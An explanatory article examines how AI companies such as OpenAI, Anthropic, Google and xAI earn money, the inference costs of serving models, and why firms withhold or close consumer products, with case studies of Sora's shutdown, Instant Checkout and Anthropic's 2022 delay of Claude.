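# Why some AI companies hold back consumer products, and which business models can pay for safety

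## How AI companies earn money, and what it means to hold a product back

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop large language models, the programs behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and earn money by letting people and businesses use them. They also withhold some products, which can mean declining to develop a product, keeping a finished one for internal use, launching it late, limiting it to approved customers or taking it off the market. Withholding is sometimes part of a company's safety posture, the set of costly limits it accepts to reduce harm, such as tests, refusals, delays and restricted access. Companies also withhold products for reasons that have little to do with harm, such as when a product loses money or they have a better use for the chips. A company's announcement alone is rarely enough to establish the reason, but outsiders can check it against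 the company's costs and revenues.

### What one answer costs

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is often a short word or part of a longer one, and each takes a round of calculation on specialised and expensive chips. The inference cost is the cost of the computing used each time a model answers a request. It grows with the length of the request and the answer, and it grows much faster when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps and generating text at each. An analyst, Rolfes, says in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that costs go up as customers deploy more agents, the agents complete more steps, and each task takes more tokens.

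Serving one more page on a social network costs almost nothing. The network's computers only have to fetch a stored post or photograph and pick an advertisement to put beside it. Ranking the feed takes some computing and video takes bandwidth, but both cost very little per view.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That was 55% of its revenue, down from 201% a year earlier. Some of the money went into developing new models, so inference alone cost less than 55% of revenue. By comparison, Meta's total costs, including salaries and its own heavy AI spending, were about 65% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, based on its published results (Meta, 2026) and excluding a one-off legal charge.

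### Four ways of charging

Because each use costs the company money, how it charges matters a great deal. One more hour of use has a computing cost, *c*, and its effect on profit depends on how much revenue, if any, that hour adds.

A flat subscription, such as the paid consumer plans for ChatGPT and Claude, charges a fixed monthly fee for use within limits. The extra hour brings in no revenue and costs *c*, so profit falls by *c*. In any given month, the company therefore earns most from subscribers who seldom log in. But people who never open a product tend to cancel, so the company wants them to use it enough to keep subscribing. Use beyond that point lowers profit, which gives the company reason to cap use, steer people to a smaller model or leave out features that consume a lot of computing. Rolfes expects Claude's flat subscriptions to disappear as people give it longer tasks.

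Under consumption-based pricing, customers pay by use, usually per token. If an hour's tokens sell for *p* and the inference cost is *c*, each extra hour adds *p* − *c*, so the company gains from more use whenever the price exceeds the inference cost. Anthropic calls its version "pay-for-intelligence" and expects it to remain the "substantial majority" of revenue, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reported. Revenue can grow very fast without new customers. The Indian Express gave Anthropic's net revenue retention as roughly 900%, which means that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, even after subtracting those who left. Revenue can also fall if customers economize. By mid-2026 some companies were already looking at cheaper models and at which tasks justified expensive tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*.

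An enterprise contract is an agreement with a business or public body that buys AI for its work. It can use either kind of pricing. With a fixed fee per employee, an extra hour of use costs the seller *c*, as with a consumer subscription; with metering, it earns the seller *p* − *c*. Unlike a consumer subscriber, the employer pays for AI that other people use, so it loses money on an hour that produces no useful work, and it decides whether to renew. That should reward usefulness over time spent, but only as far as the employer can measure usefulness. Enterprise customers are not always committed to staying. Rolfes called Anthropic's revenue repeatable but not necessarily contractual, and Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* noted the company's warning that many large clients had no long-term contract. There is some evidence that business customers do shift their spending between suppliers. Mint's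 *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* cites an analysis by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, covering some 120,000 companies that use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools. Anthropic's share of their spending fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to about half by September. Companies that buy through such a service can switch more easily than most, so the figure probably exaggerates how readily business customers switch in general.

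With advertising, the user pays nothing and the extra hour brings in *a*, the number of ads shown in it times the price per ad. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta delivered 10% more ads than a year before at an average price 14% higher, a combined increase of about 25%, and its total revenue grew by 26%. For a social network, *c* is close to zero, so nearly every additional hour is profitable. For a chatbot, the hour is profitable only if *a* exceeds *c*. But showing no ads may be worse, because a free user then costs *c* an hour and brings in nothing. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which leaves over a billion who do not.

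Unit economics, meaning revenue minus cost for one user or one use, also applies to safety limits. When a model refuses a request, a company that charges per token loses *p* − *c* on the answer. A company that charges a flat fee saves most of *c* that day, and loses money only if repeated refusals drive the subscriber away. A company funded by advertising loses little from the refusal itself, but more if the conversation ends there. The same refusal policy therefore costs a different amount under each business model, before counting lawsuits, reputation or the harm the refusal may have prevented.

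### Who pays

AI companies often describe their size by a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In a fast-growing company, this is much higher than the revenue booked over the year. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the company's run rate for 2025 as more than $20 billion, which ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans* presented as money made in that year. OpenAI actually generated $13.1 billion in revenue in 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) explained that OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent use. The run rate was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier. Advertising in ChatGPT, which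 began in February, had by then reached a run rate of $3 billion, about 6% of the total.

OpenAI's sales shifted from mostly consumers to mostly businesses in 2026. In March, Friar put the mix at about 60% consumers and 40% enterprise. On 4 November, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that businesses now brought in the majority, according to CNA's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Mint dates the shift to the third quarter, when OpenAI's coding tools caught on. Arguments that treat OpenAI as mainly a consumer company are therefore out of date.

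The table below gives booked revenue for July to September 2026. The figures for Alphabet, Google's parent company, come from Infobae's *Alphabet (Google) reduce un 25% el beneficio en el tercer trimestre* (2026) and TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* gives the revenue of SpaceX's whole AI unit, which also includes the social network X and a data-centre business.

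| Company | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Who pays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $10 billion | Businesses, more than half; then consumers; advertisers a small part | PYMNTS, CNA |
| Anthropic | about $17 billion | Businesses, roughly 80% by Rolfes's estimate from earlier in the year; consumer subscribers | PYMNTS, Morningstar |
| Alphabet (Google) | $127.6 billion | Advertisers 64%; cloud customers 24%; subscriptions, platforms and devices 11% | Infobae, TheWrap |
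| Meta | $64.6 billion | Advertisers, for nearly all of it | Meta |
| xAI (SpaceX's AI unit) | $7.6 billion | Mostly other AI developers renting computing; also users of Grok and X | KSL |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals are not quite comparable. The Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) points out that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This inflates Anthropic's lead by an unknown amount. The Alphabet and Meta rows describe entire companies, and Gemini's earnings are spread across all three of Alphabet's lines. xAI's row is mainly rental income. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3* lists wider use of Grok among the causes of growth, along with new cloud agreements and the purchase of Cursor, a coding tool.

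The companies also differ in how easily they can afford an unprofitable decision. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter, which was more than its revenue. Anthropic lost $567 million. Meta made an operating profit of $13 billion even after the legal charge, and can fund an AI product that earns nothing for a long time. However, Meta and Alphabet both spent more cash in the quarter than their businesses generated.

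### Forms of withholding, and reasons for it

A company can hold back a product at different stages. It may choose never to build it. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* observed, for example, that Anthropic is not building an advertising network. A company may also build a product but keep it internal, as Anthropic did with Claude for part of 2022. If the company later releases that product, it has delayed the release rather than prevented it. Delay can also begin before a model is trained, as when Anthropic put off training a powerful new model over security concerns. In a restricted release, the company offers a model or capability only to approved customers, or to the public with parts blocked. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, for example, give selected companies access to cybersecurity models. A company can also withdraw a product after launch, as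 OpenAI did with its video app Sora in March 2026.

The way a company holds a product back doesn't show why it did so. Companies that present themselves as safety-focused prefer to cite danger, as Anthropic did for the training delay. A simpler reason is cost, when the product loses money on each unit and nobody expects that to improve soon enough.

Scarce computing can be a reason to hold back even a profitable product, because another product might use the same chips more profitably. Friar reported that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025 while its revenue run rate went from $2 billion to over $20 billion, and she argued that more computing would have brought in customers faster. Her figures are consistent with that but don't prove it, since rising revenue also makes it easier to buy computing, and OpenAI was raising money for data centres at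 the time. If she is right, a product has to earn back both its inference cost and its opportunity cost of compute, which is what the same chips would have earned in their best alternative use. SpaceX has a market price for that opportunity cost because it rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, both rivals of Grok, and gives up that rent on any chips it keeps for Grok.

A company that holds back a product to stay focused is saving staff time and management attention more than chips. In March, OpenAI's executives spoke of pulling back from "side quests" to serve business and coding customers. Reputation matters most to a company whose customers can leave easily. Anthropic gets about a quarter of its revenue from five customers, so it would have reason to avoid an embarrassing consumer product even if that product were cheap and legal. The law can discourage a release through both rules and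 liability. Axios mentioned a planned American executive order that could require companies to share new models with regulators before release. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health, a figure relevant to any company planning a chatbot for teenagers.

A company can have several of these reasons for one decision. Sora reportedly cost around $15 million a day to run and was also peripheral to OpenAI's main business. Anthropic may have no advertising business on principle, but it may also have too few consumers to attract advertisers. An Emarketer analyst told MediaPost that Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". A rough way to separate the reasons is to ask what the company would do if one of them went away. If chips became cheaper, it would bring back a product it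 had withheld because of cost, but not one it had withheld because of danger. Outsiders can't run that experiment, but they can watch how a company responds when prices fall or rivals launch products. That response is better evidence of its reasons than the explanation it gave at the time of the decision.

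## When a consumer AI product costs more than it earns

Of all the reasons for withholding a product, cost is the easiest for outsiders to check. If some people pay for a product and others use it free, the company's monthly margin on the average user is:

margin per user = (share who pay × fee) + advertising revenue per user − (uses × inference cost per use)

The formula leaves out salaries, marketing and the cost of training the model, so a product with a positive margin can still lose money overall. If the margin is negative, every extra user of the same kind adds to the loss.

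### What $20 buys in AI video

Sora, the video app that OpenAI withdrew in 2026, turned written descriptions into short clips. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, estimated that a ten-second clip could cost OpenAI about $1.30 (Futurism, *Sora-ing Costs*). *Why Sora failed* (Asplund, 2026), an analysis for the investor-research firm Sacra, estimates that such a clip takes about 40 minutes of computing on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. At $1.30 a clip, that implies a rental price of just under $2 an hour. OpenAI charged outside developers $1 for a ten-second clip from the standard Sora 2 model and $3 for one from Sora 2 Pro, so Mathivanan's estimate is probably in the right range. OpenAI has not published the true cost.

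At $1.30 a clip, the $20 monthly fee for ChatGPT Plus, which included Sora, covers about 15 clips. In practice it covers fewer, because it also has to pay for everything else the subscriber does with ChatGPT. The table below shows the margin on a user who makes one clip a day, or 30 a month, and sees no advertising. The second row assumes that 5.6% of users pay, based on the figures of about 50 million subscribers and 900 million weekly ChatGPT users that Jacobs gives in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. The share was higher later in 2026.

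| Monthly margin per user, 30 clips | At $1.30 per clip | At $0.13 per clip |
|---|---|---|
| Every user pays $20 | −$19.00 | +$16.10 |
| 5.6% of users pay $20 | −$37.88 | −$2.78 |

A tenfold fall in cost makes the subscriber profitable, and the fee then covers about 153 clips. The same fall isn't enough when most users pay nothing, because revenue then averages $1.12 per user, which covers eight clips a month at the lower cost and less than one at the higher cost. Advertising would have to bring in another $2.78 per user to cover the computing. Cheaper clips might also lead people to make more of them. Limits on free use help only up to a point. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* reports that OpenAI cut the free allowance to six clips a day in late 2025. At $1.30 per clip, someone who used all of it would still have cost $234 a month.

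Advertising works badly for clips with few viewers because the company pays once to generate a clip and earns money only when people watch it. If advertisers paid $5 per thousand views (a round number for illustration), a $1.30 clip would need 260 views to break even. A clip sent to three friends would have to earn 43 cents per view. Within weeks of the app's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Sora update #1* that people were making more videos than expected, many for very small audiences, and that OpenAI would have to "somehow make money for video generation". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he said that no advertising model could cover the cost of memes made for three friends, and that people would have to pay for some of their clips.

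### When the chips are worth more elsewhere

A product can sell at a profit and still not cover the opportunity cost of its compute. Suppose, with invented prices, that a company sells ten-second video clips for $1.60 each, 30 cents more than they cost to make. If each clip takes 40 minutes of GPU time, one GPU makes 1.5 clips an hour, for a profit of 45 cents. If a coding tool would earn $2 in that hour after paying for the GPU, the company gives up $1.55 for every GPU hour it spends on video. It would have to charge about $2.63 per clip to match the coding tool's profit.

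This reasoning holds only while chips are scarce. A company that could rent as many GPUs as it wanted would run both products, since both cover their costs. In the Stratechery interview in October 2025, Altman called it "brutally difficult" to build enough infrastructure, but when asked about capacity constraints, he said much more capacity was coming. By March 2026, finance chief Friar was speaking of "hard choices" about where to use capacity, according to City AM's *OpenAI sharpens its focus as Sora falls and funding web tightens*.

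OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was competing for the same chips. It reportedly passed $1 billion in annualized revenue in January 2026, according to MPost's *OpenAI Pulls The Plug On Sora*, or about $2.7 million a day. Purchases inside the Sora app that month came to $367,000, or about $12,000 a day, by the estimate in ContentGrip's *OpenAI's Sora app hits a wall after early success*. A proper comparison would need profit per chip, which these figures don't give, and Sora also helped sell ChatGPT subscriptions. Still, Codex would have earned more revenue per chip than Sora's in-app sales unless it used more than 200 times as many chips.

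### Sora from launch to closure

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024 and released the app at the end of September 2025, with a TikTok-style feed and a feature that let people put themselves into videos. The app topped Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

The research firm Appfigures estimated that Sora's downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November 2025 to 1.1 million in February 2026, as iAfrica reported. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* gives Appfigures' estimates for December and January as 2.2 million and 1.2 million. The app earned an estimated $2.1 million from in-app purchases over its lifetime, or about 20 cents for each of its roughly 11 million downloads. That is less than a sixth of the estimated cost of one clip. However,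 most of Sora's revenue came through ChatGPT's paid plans, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Outsiders can't tell how many people subscribed because of Sora.

OpenAI did find one large partner in Disney, which agreed in December 2025 to license more than 200 of its characters for Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. According to a source quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*, Disney also agreed to build products on OpenAI's models and give ChatGPT to its employees.

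By then OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic, which had no image or video generator to support and was winning over software developers with its coding tools. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff in March 2026 about the retreat from "side quests". Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were already looking for projects to cut (Arámburo, 2026, *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business*).

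OpenAI announced on 24 March that it would close Sora. The app would shut down after 26 April, and the API, which let developers use Sora in their own software, after 24 September. OpenAI also dropped plans for video inside ChatGPT and cancelled the training of a new video model. The chips went to a model code-named Spud, which was to run coding and business products, and the Sora researchers turned to longer-term work such as robotics. The decision seems to have been sudden. OpenAI had published new safety tools for Sora two days earlier, and TechFinitive cites reports that Disney's team learned of the closure half an hour after meeting OpenAI about a joint project. The Disney deal collapsed before any money had changed hands.

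Altman's explanation was "It's always about compute." He told the *Mostly Human* podcast that OpenAI had to concentrate its computing and staff on the next generation of models and agents, and he compared the decision to closing its robotics project to work on GPT-3. At Sora's launch, he had promised that if most users did not feel after six months that Sora had made their lives better, OpenAI would change it or, failing that, discontinue it. Reece (2026) quoted that promise when the closure came almost exactly six months later. In its statement to TechFinitive, however, OpenAI cited focus and growing demand for computing and did not mention how users felt.

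### Where the $1 million and $15 million come from

Press reports of Sora's daily cost range from $1 million to $15 million. Forbes published the higher estimate in autumn 2025, soon after the app launched. At $1.30 per clip, it implies about 11.5 million clips a day, or 11 to 12 for each of the app's roughly one million daily users at its peak. That seems high, because Altman said that only 30-something percent of active users were making videos in the first days. In April 2026, Asplund still put the daily cost at $15 million, although the number of users had halved and OpenAI had cut the free allowance.

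The lower figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported after the closure that Sora "was losing roughly a million dollars a day". The newspaper attributed this sentence, which Kotaku quotes, to a single unnamed person. A loss is cost minus revenue, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* and others repeated the figure as a cost. The difference is small if the only revenue was in-app purchases, and larger if OpenAI credited Sora with part of its subscription income. It is also unclear from the sentence whether the loss included training and salaries.

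Both figures could be roughly right for different months. If a third of Sora's remaining half a million users each made six clips a day, those million clips would cost $1.3 million. This is close to the Journal's figure, and although it depends on a guess about how many clips people made, it suggests that about $1 million is more plausible for early 2026.

The explanation for the closure depends on which figure is closer. At $15 million a day, Sora would have cost about $5.5 billion a year, which might have been reason enough to close it. A loss of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, less than 2% of the $20.9 billion operating loss that Jacobs reports for OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI had announced $110 billion of new investment the month before and could have covered that smaller loss for years. Disney's $1 billion alone would have covered it for more than two and a half years, although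 Disney would have received shares in return. If the lower figure is closer, OpenAI had the money to keep Sora but wanted the chips for something else. At just under $2 an hour per GPU, $1 million a day rents about 21,000 GPUs around the clock.

Weak demand mattered too. Losing users reduced the computing bill but made it harder to believe that Sora would ever repay the investment. Sora 2 Pro had fallen to 19th in a ranking of video models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so staying competitive would probably have required another expensive training run.

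### Deepfakes and copyright as a rival explanation

Sora also caused OpenAI legal and public-relations trouble. People used it to make deepfakes, or realistic fake videos, of real people, including Martin Luther King Jr. and Michael Jackson. OpenAI cracked down only after protests from family estates and an actors' union, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). The Motion Picture Association objected to the app's use of copyrighted characters, and some OpenAI employees worried that low-quality videos would damage the brand. Axios pointed out that closing Sora removed a category of copyright and safety risk before OpenAI's expected first public sale of shares. A company preparing for such a sale might well prefer to cite scarce chips rather than lawsuits as its reason for closing a product.

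OpenAI's conduct fits the economic explanation better. After the complaints, it kept Sora open, gave rights holders more control over their characters and then signed a licensing deal with Disney. When it later closed Sora, it left the API running for another six months, which would be strange if it had thought the videos too dangerous to offer. It also moved the chips to agents that act on a user's behalf, which raise untested liability questions of their own.

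OpenAI also kept the image generator in ChatGPT. Images raise many of the same problems with copyright and fake pictures of real people, but they need far less computing than video. However, Altman told Stratechery that rights holders reacted much more strongly to video because it feels more real, so a company worried only about lawsuits might have made the same choice.

Legal risk may still have contributed. Lawyers, moderation and possible settlements add costs that make a weak product less attractive, even if they would not have closed a successful one. Altman reportedly also said on the podcast that competing for people's viewing time would have pushed OpenAI into decisions it did not want to make. This account comes from Wideframe's *What Altman Said on the Mostly Human Podcast*, a blog post by a company that sells video software. If he meant it, OpenAI's safety posture was part of the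 reason, though OpenAI had itself built the app around a feed.

### Why Google and ByteDance stayed in video

Google and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, also pay to generate AI video, but both kept offering it. Asplund attributes this to the huge video platform each company owns. These platforms supply new videos for training and records of what people watch, while OpenAI had to get such material through deals with companies like Shutterstock and Disney. ByteDance also owns CapCut, an editing tool that makes generated clips more useful.

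Owning the platform also changes the advertising term in the margin formula. People often watched Sora's clips on TikTok and Instagram, where OpenAI had paid to generate the video but another company sold the advertising beside it. When someone makes a clip with Google's model Veo and posts it on YouTube, Google pays for the computing but can also earn money from every view. The revenue from one popular clip can then cover the computing costs of many that nobody watches.

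These companies can also cover a loss with profits from other businesses, but consumer products still use chips that Google, for example, could rent to cloud customers. Around the end of 2025, Google was restricting use of its image generator, Nano Banana Pro, much as OpenAI was restricting Sora. According to Wideframe, Google released a cheaper version of Veo a week after OpenAI announced Sora's closure. This is consistent with Google finding video expensive but still wanting to offer it. However, Asplund's account is an outside analyst's view, and the companies may have other reasons.

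OpenAI had similar hopes for Sora. According to AP, it released the app partly to win the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos bring to TikTok and YouTube. Losing money at first can make sense if users stay. If the average user costs the company $10 before the product becomes profitable and earns it $1 a month afterwards, the company recovers its money only if that user stays for ten more months. Many of Sora's users left sooner than that. OpenAI takes the same risk with ChatGPT's free users, but most of them have stayed, and it can now show them advertisements.

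Falling inference costs make it easier to wait for a profit, since a clip that loses money today might make money in two years. The data users generate can also be valuable. But part of Sora's value to OpenAI was the research, which it could continue without a consumer app. OpenAI said the Sora team would keep working on simulating the physical world to help develop robots. Reece expected the video model to return later without the social app. If it returns when computing gets cheaper, that would support the economic explanation.

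### Instant Checkout and the turn to business customers

On the day it announced Sora's closure, OpenAI also dropped Instant Checkout, a feature launched in September 2025 that let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI explained at the launch that ChatGPT sent each order's details to the shop, which took the payment through its usual provider and handled delivery. Processing an order needs little computing beyond the shopping conversation before it, so inference cost probably wasn't the problem.

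The feature was bad at producing sales. Walmart's Daniel Danker said that its conversion rate, the share of shoppers who buy, was a third as high for purchases inside ChatGPT as when people clicked through to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). Differences in the products sold each way may explain some of that gap, but few retailers would accept such a low rate in return for convenience.

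Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* cites a report that only a dozen merchants on Shopify, a service for running online shops, were using Instant Checkout. Shopify put the number closer to 30, out of millions of merchants.

Altman had known that this might happen. In October, Stratechery's interviewer told him that some social networks had abandoned similar features because of poor sales. Altman said he didn't know why they had, but that OpenAI might learn the same lesson. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) said that the first version had not given merchants enough flexibility, and that they could now use their own checkouts. It did not mention poor sales. ChatGPT still helped people choose what to buy, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026) argued that this created an opening for retail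 advertising, a business that OpenAI has since expanded.

Sora and Instant Checkout failed for different reasons, but both took up staff time that OpenAI wanted for coding and business products. Heath (2026) described OpenAI as closing "side bets" to free resources for coding agents. The company also planned to combine ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser in a single application, and it reportedly paused its plans for adult content in ChatGPT.

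OpenAI continued its other consumer work, however, keeping the free version of ChatGPT, testing advertising in it and developing a hardware device. Its sales later shifted towards businesses, which is consistent with Altman's claim that the chips had a better use but doesn't show how much of the new business sales came from the chips that had been running Sora.

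## Why a company declines a product it could build

OpenAI closed Sora and Instant Checkout after launching them, so outsiders could compare its explanations with estimates of downloads, sales and costs. They have much less evidence when a product never launches. Anthropic held back its first chatbot for most of 2022 and has never offered an image or video generator. Safe Superintelligence planned to sell nothing until it reached its main goal. Danger, cost and a wish to stay focused are possible reasons in each case.

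### When a safety reason is credible

A company withholds a product when the profit it expects from the release is less than the most it would give up to prevent the harm it expects the release to cause. Profit here means what remains after paying for computing and staff and allowing for lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and whatever else the same chips could have earned. A company that cares only about profit would give up nothing to prevent harm, so it withholds a product only when this profit would be negative. Withholding a product is therefore evidence of concern for safety only if this profit would have been positive. If a company withholds a product that would have earned it $500 million, that suggests it would give up more than $500 million to prevent the harm.

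If *V* later rises to $2 billion and the company releases the product even though the danger hasn't changed, *H* was between the two figures. If it still holds back, *H* is more than $2 billion. *V* often rises because a rival has sold a lot of a similar product.

The timing of the explanation also matters, because a company that explains itself afterwards can choose whichever reason sounds best. If it announces the reason in advance and says what would have to change before a release, outsiders can later check whether the danger went away or the company gave in. A safety reason is credible when the company gives up something profitable, says so beforehand, and keeps to its decision when holding back means giving up more profit.

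This test can miss sincere reasons. A product can be both dangerous and unprofitable, and a company that holds it back may mean what it says about the danger. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, said in *Inside Anthropic* (Perrigo, TIME, 2024) that the company was betting that "a safer technology makes more money". If he is right, a sincere company will seldom have to give up much. Reports of how much a company sacrificed also usually come from the company itself. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes this even harder. He is in a good position to know, but he benefits if people believe it.

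### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, according to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Perrigo writes that training ended that summer and that the chatbot was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Anthropic kept it for safety research and internal testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Claude followed in March 2023.

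Amodei explained the decision in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said the technology was so new that the company wasn't sure of its safety properties, and that it wasn't sure it wanted to be the one to start a race. In a podcast interview reported by NDTV in 2026, he added that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful these models were. A popular chatbot would have shown those companies and their investors how much money there was to make, giving each company a reason to launch quickly and test less. *Core views* describes a similar worry. Anthropic wanted to study the most capable models without speeding up the deployment of dangerous ones, so it tried to be careful even about demonstrating what its models could do.

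Amodei compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For AI companies, cooperating would mean waiting to launch, which would give them all more time for testing. If one waits and another launches, the second takes the market and the race starts anyway, which is roughly what happened. Amodei puts the delay in releasing Claude at about six months, so it could presumably have come out around September 2022. Holding it back would then have postponed the race by two or three months, until ChatGPT appeared. Amodei estimates that "probably the world gained a few months".

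Waiting may also have harmed safety. Perrigo notes that ChatGPT alerted regulators to the dangers of AI, and an earlier chatbot might have done so sooner. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people have used it, which limits what a company can learn from internal testing. When Perrigo asked him about the decision to wait, Amodei said he suspected it was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

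Amodei has called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said that it probably cost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo puts the likely loss in the billions of dollars but doesn't show a calculation. Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini, as MediaPost reported. The delay explains only part of this gap. Google opened Gemini, then called Bard, to the public in the same month as Claude, but it could promote its chatbot through its search engine and Android phones. Anthropic had no such audience and went on to concentrate on businesses. If Claude had been released in September 2022, it might have had ChatGPT's success, but it might also have remained an impressive product from a little-known company.

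The test depends on how much Amodei expected to lose in 2022, before anyone knew how popular a chatbot could be. Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring Anthropic fame and fortune. To use invented figures, even a 5% chance of building a $20 billion business would have been worth $1 billion on average, a lot for a company with about 50 employees. But Anthropic also benefited from holding back, because many people who work on AI safety took the decision as a sign that it put safety above money, and that reputation probably helped it recruit them. Amodei still uses the example, as he did at the Council on Foreign Relations after the moderator mentioned that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing.

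Anthropic probably gave up something valuable, but it is less clear whether it said beforehand that it would. Its researchers warned in early 2022 that profit and prestige would push companies to deploy models they didn't understand. Some people who followed the company believed it would release only models weaker than those already on the market, though it seems never to have published such a rule. *Core views*, which explained the decision to withhold Claude, came out more than three months after ChatGPT.

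The decision is also weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave when it had more to lose by holding back. Anthropic released Claude after ChatGPT had shown what a chatbot was worth. The release was consistent with its reason for waiting, which was to avoid starting a race, because the race had already begun. But it also meant that Anthropic never had to keep to that reason when the stakes were higher. *Core views* gave a slightly different condition for the release, that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. If Anthropic ever meant that as a lasting rule, it had dropped the rule by March 2024, when it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model then available to the public.

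### Image and video generation

An image generator learns from huge numbers of pictures and produces new ones directly, including realistic photographs of things that never happened. Claude can't do this. Anthropic's *Can Claude produce images?* explains that it makes diagrams and charts by writing code that the user's browser turns into a picture. When Anthropic introduced these visuals in March 2026, it pointed out that they were not image generation, according to Engadget's *Claude can now generate charts and diagrams*.

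Anthropic has since extended the same method to more products. Claude Design, launched in April 2026, makes slides, prototypes and social media graphics, but MacRumors' *Anthropic Debuts Claude Design for Creating Prototypes, Pitch Decks, and Mockups* contrasted it with image generators like Google's Nano Banana. In October, Claude Motion began turning text, charts and existing images into short animations that users can download as video files. Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026) states that Motion uses no video generation model and creates no footage and no "AI-generated people". Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), which run to 12 November, don't list an image or video generator either. The notes omit Motion, so they are incomplete, but the launch of an image or video generator would have been hard to miss.

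Two Anthropic executives have explained this as a matter of priorities, and neither called image generators too dangerous to release. Mike Krieger, then chief product officer, said in March 2025 that the company wanted to "help people get work done". PYMNTS's *Anthropic CPO* reported that he had little interest in turning Claude into a chatty service that a billion people used for entertainment, and that Anthropic was not planning to make its own hardware. Scott White, Claude's product lead, said in Tom's Guide's *AI is giving people professional superpowers* that Anthropic had focused on helping people solve harder problems, often at work, because it saw this as the path to safe AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do.

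Amodei's explanation has more to do with harm. He told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, that consumer companies tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which rewards them for making products addictive. He thought this led to low-quality AI content and chatbots that act as girlfriends. He doubted that "the incentives point toward the good way", though he did not object to such products in principle.

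Amodei's argument is a good reason not to build a video feed like Sora's, but a weaker one for leaving image generation out of Claude, because it is about one way of making money and companies can sell images in other ways. Anthropic doesn't sell advertising. If it sold an image generator to marketing departments as part of a subscription, it would have no more reason to make it addictive than it has with Claude Design.

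Cost explains the lack of video better than the lack of images. Sora showed how expensive generated video is, and Anthropic had fewer chips than its rivals. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told Kahn it was "a minor player, comparatively" in computing. Images are cheaper, but Anthropic would still have to train a separate model and hire people who know how to build one. Copyright claims could add to the cost. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, and Kahn writes that losing in court might have bankrupted it. The settlement would have given it reason to be careful about training a model on other people's pictures.

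Krieger also told Kahn that Anthropic makes versions of Claude for particular professions only if the product helps solve a hard problem in general intelligence or speeds up the development of more capable AI. Claude Code, its coding tool, qualifies because it can help write the software for later models. Most image generators would not qualify, but video might because of its possible use in robotics. That possible use is a reason to do the research rather than to offer an app.

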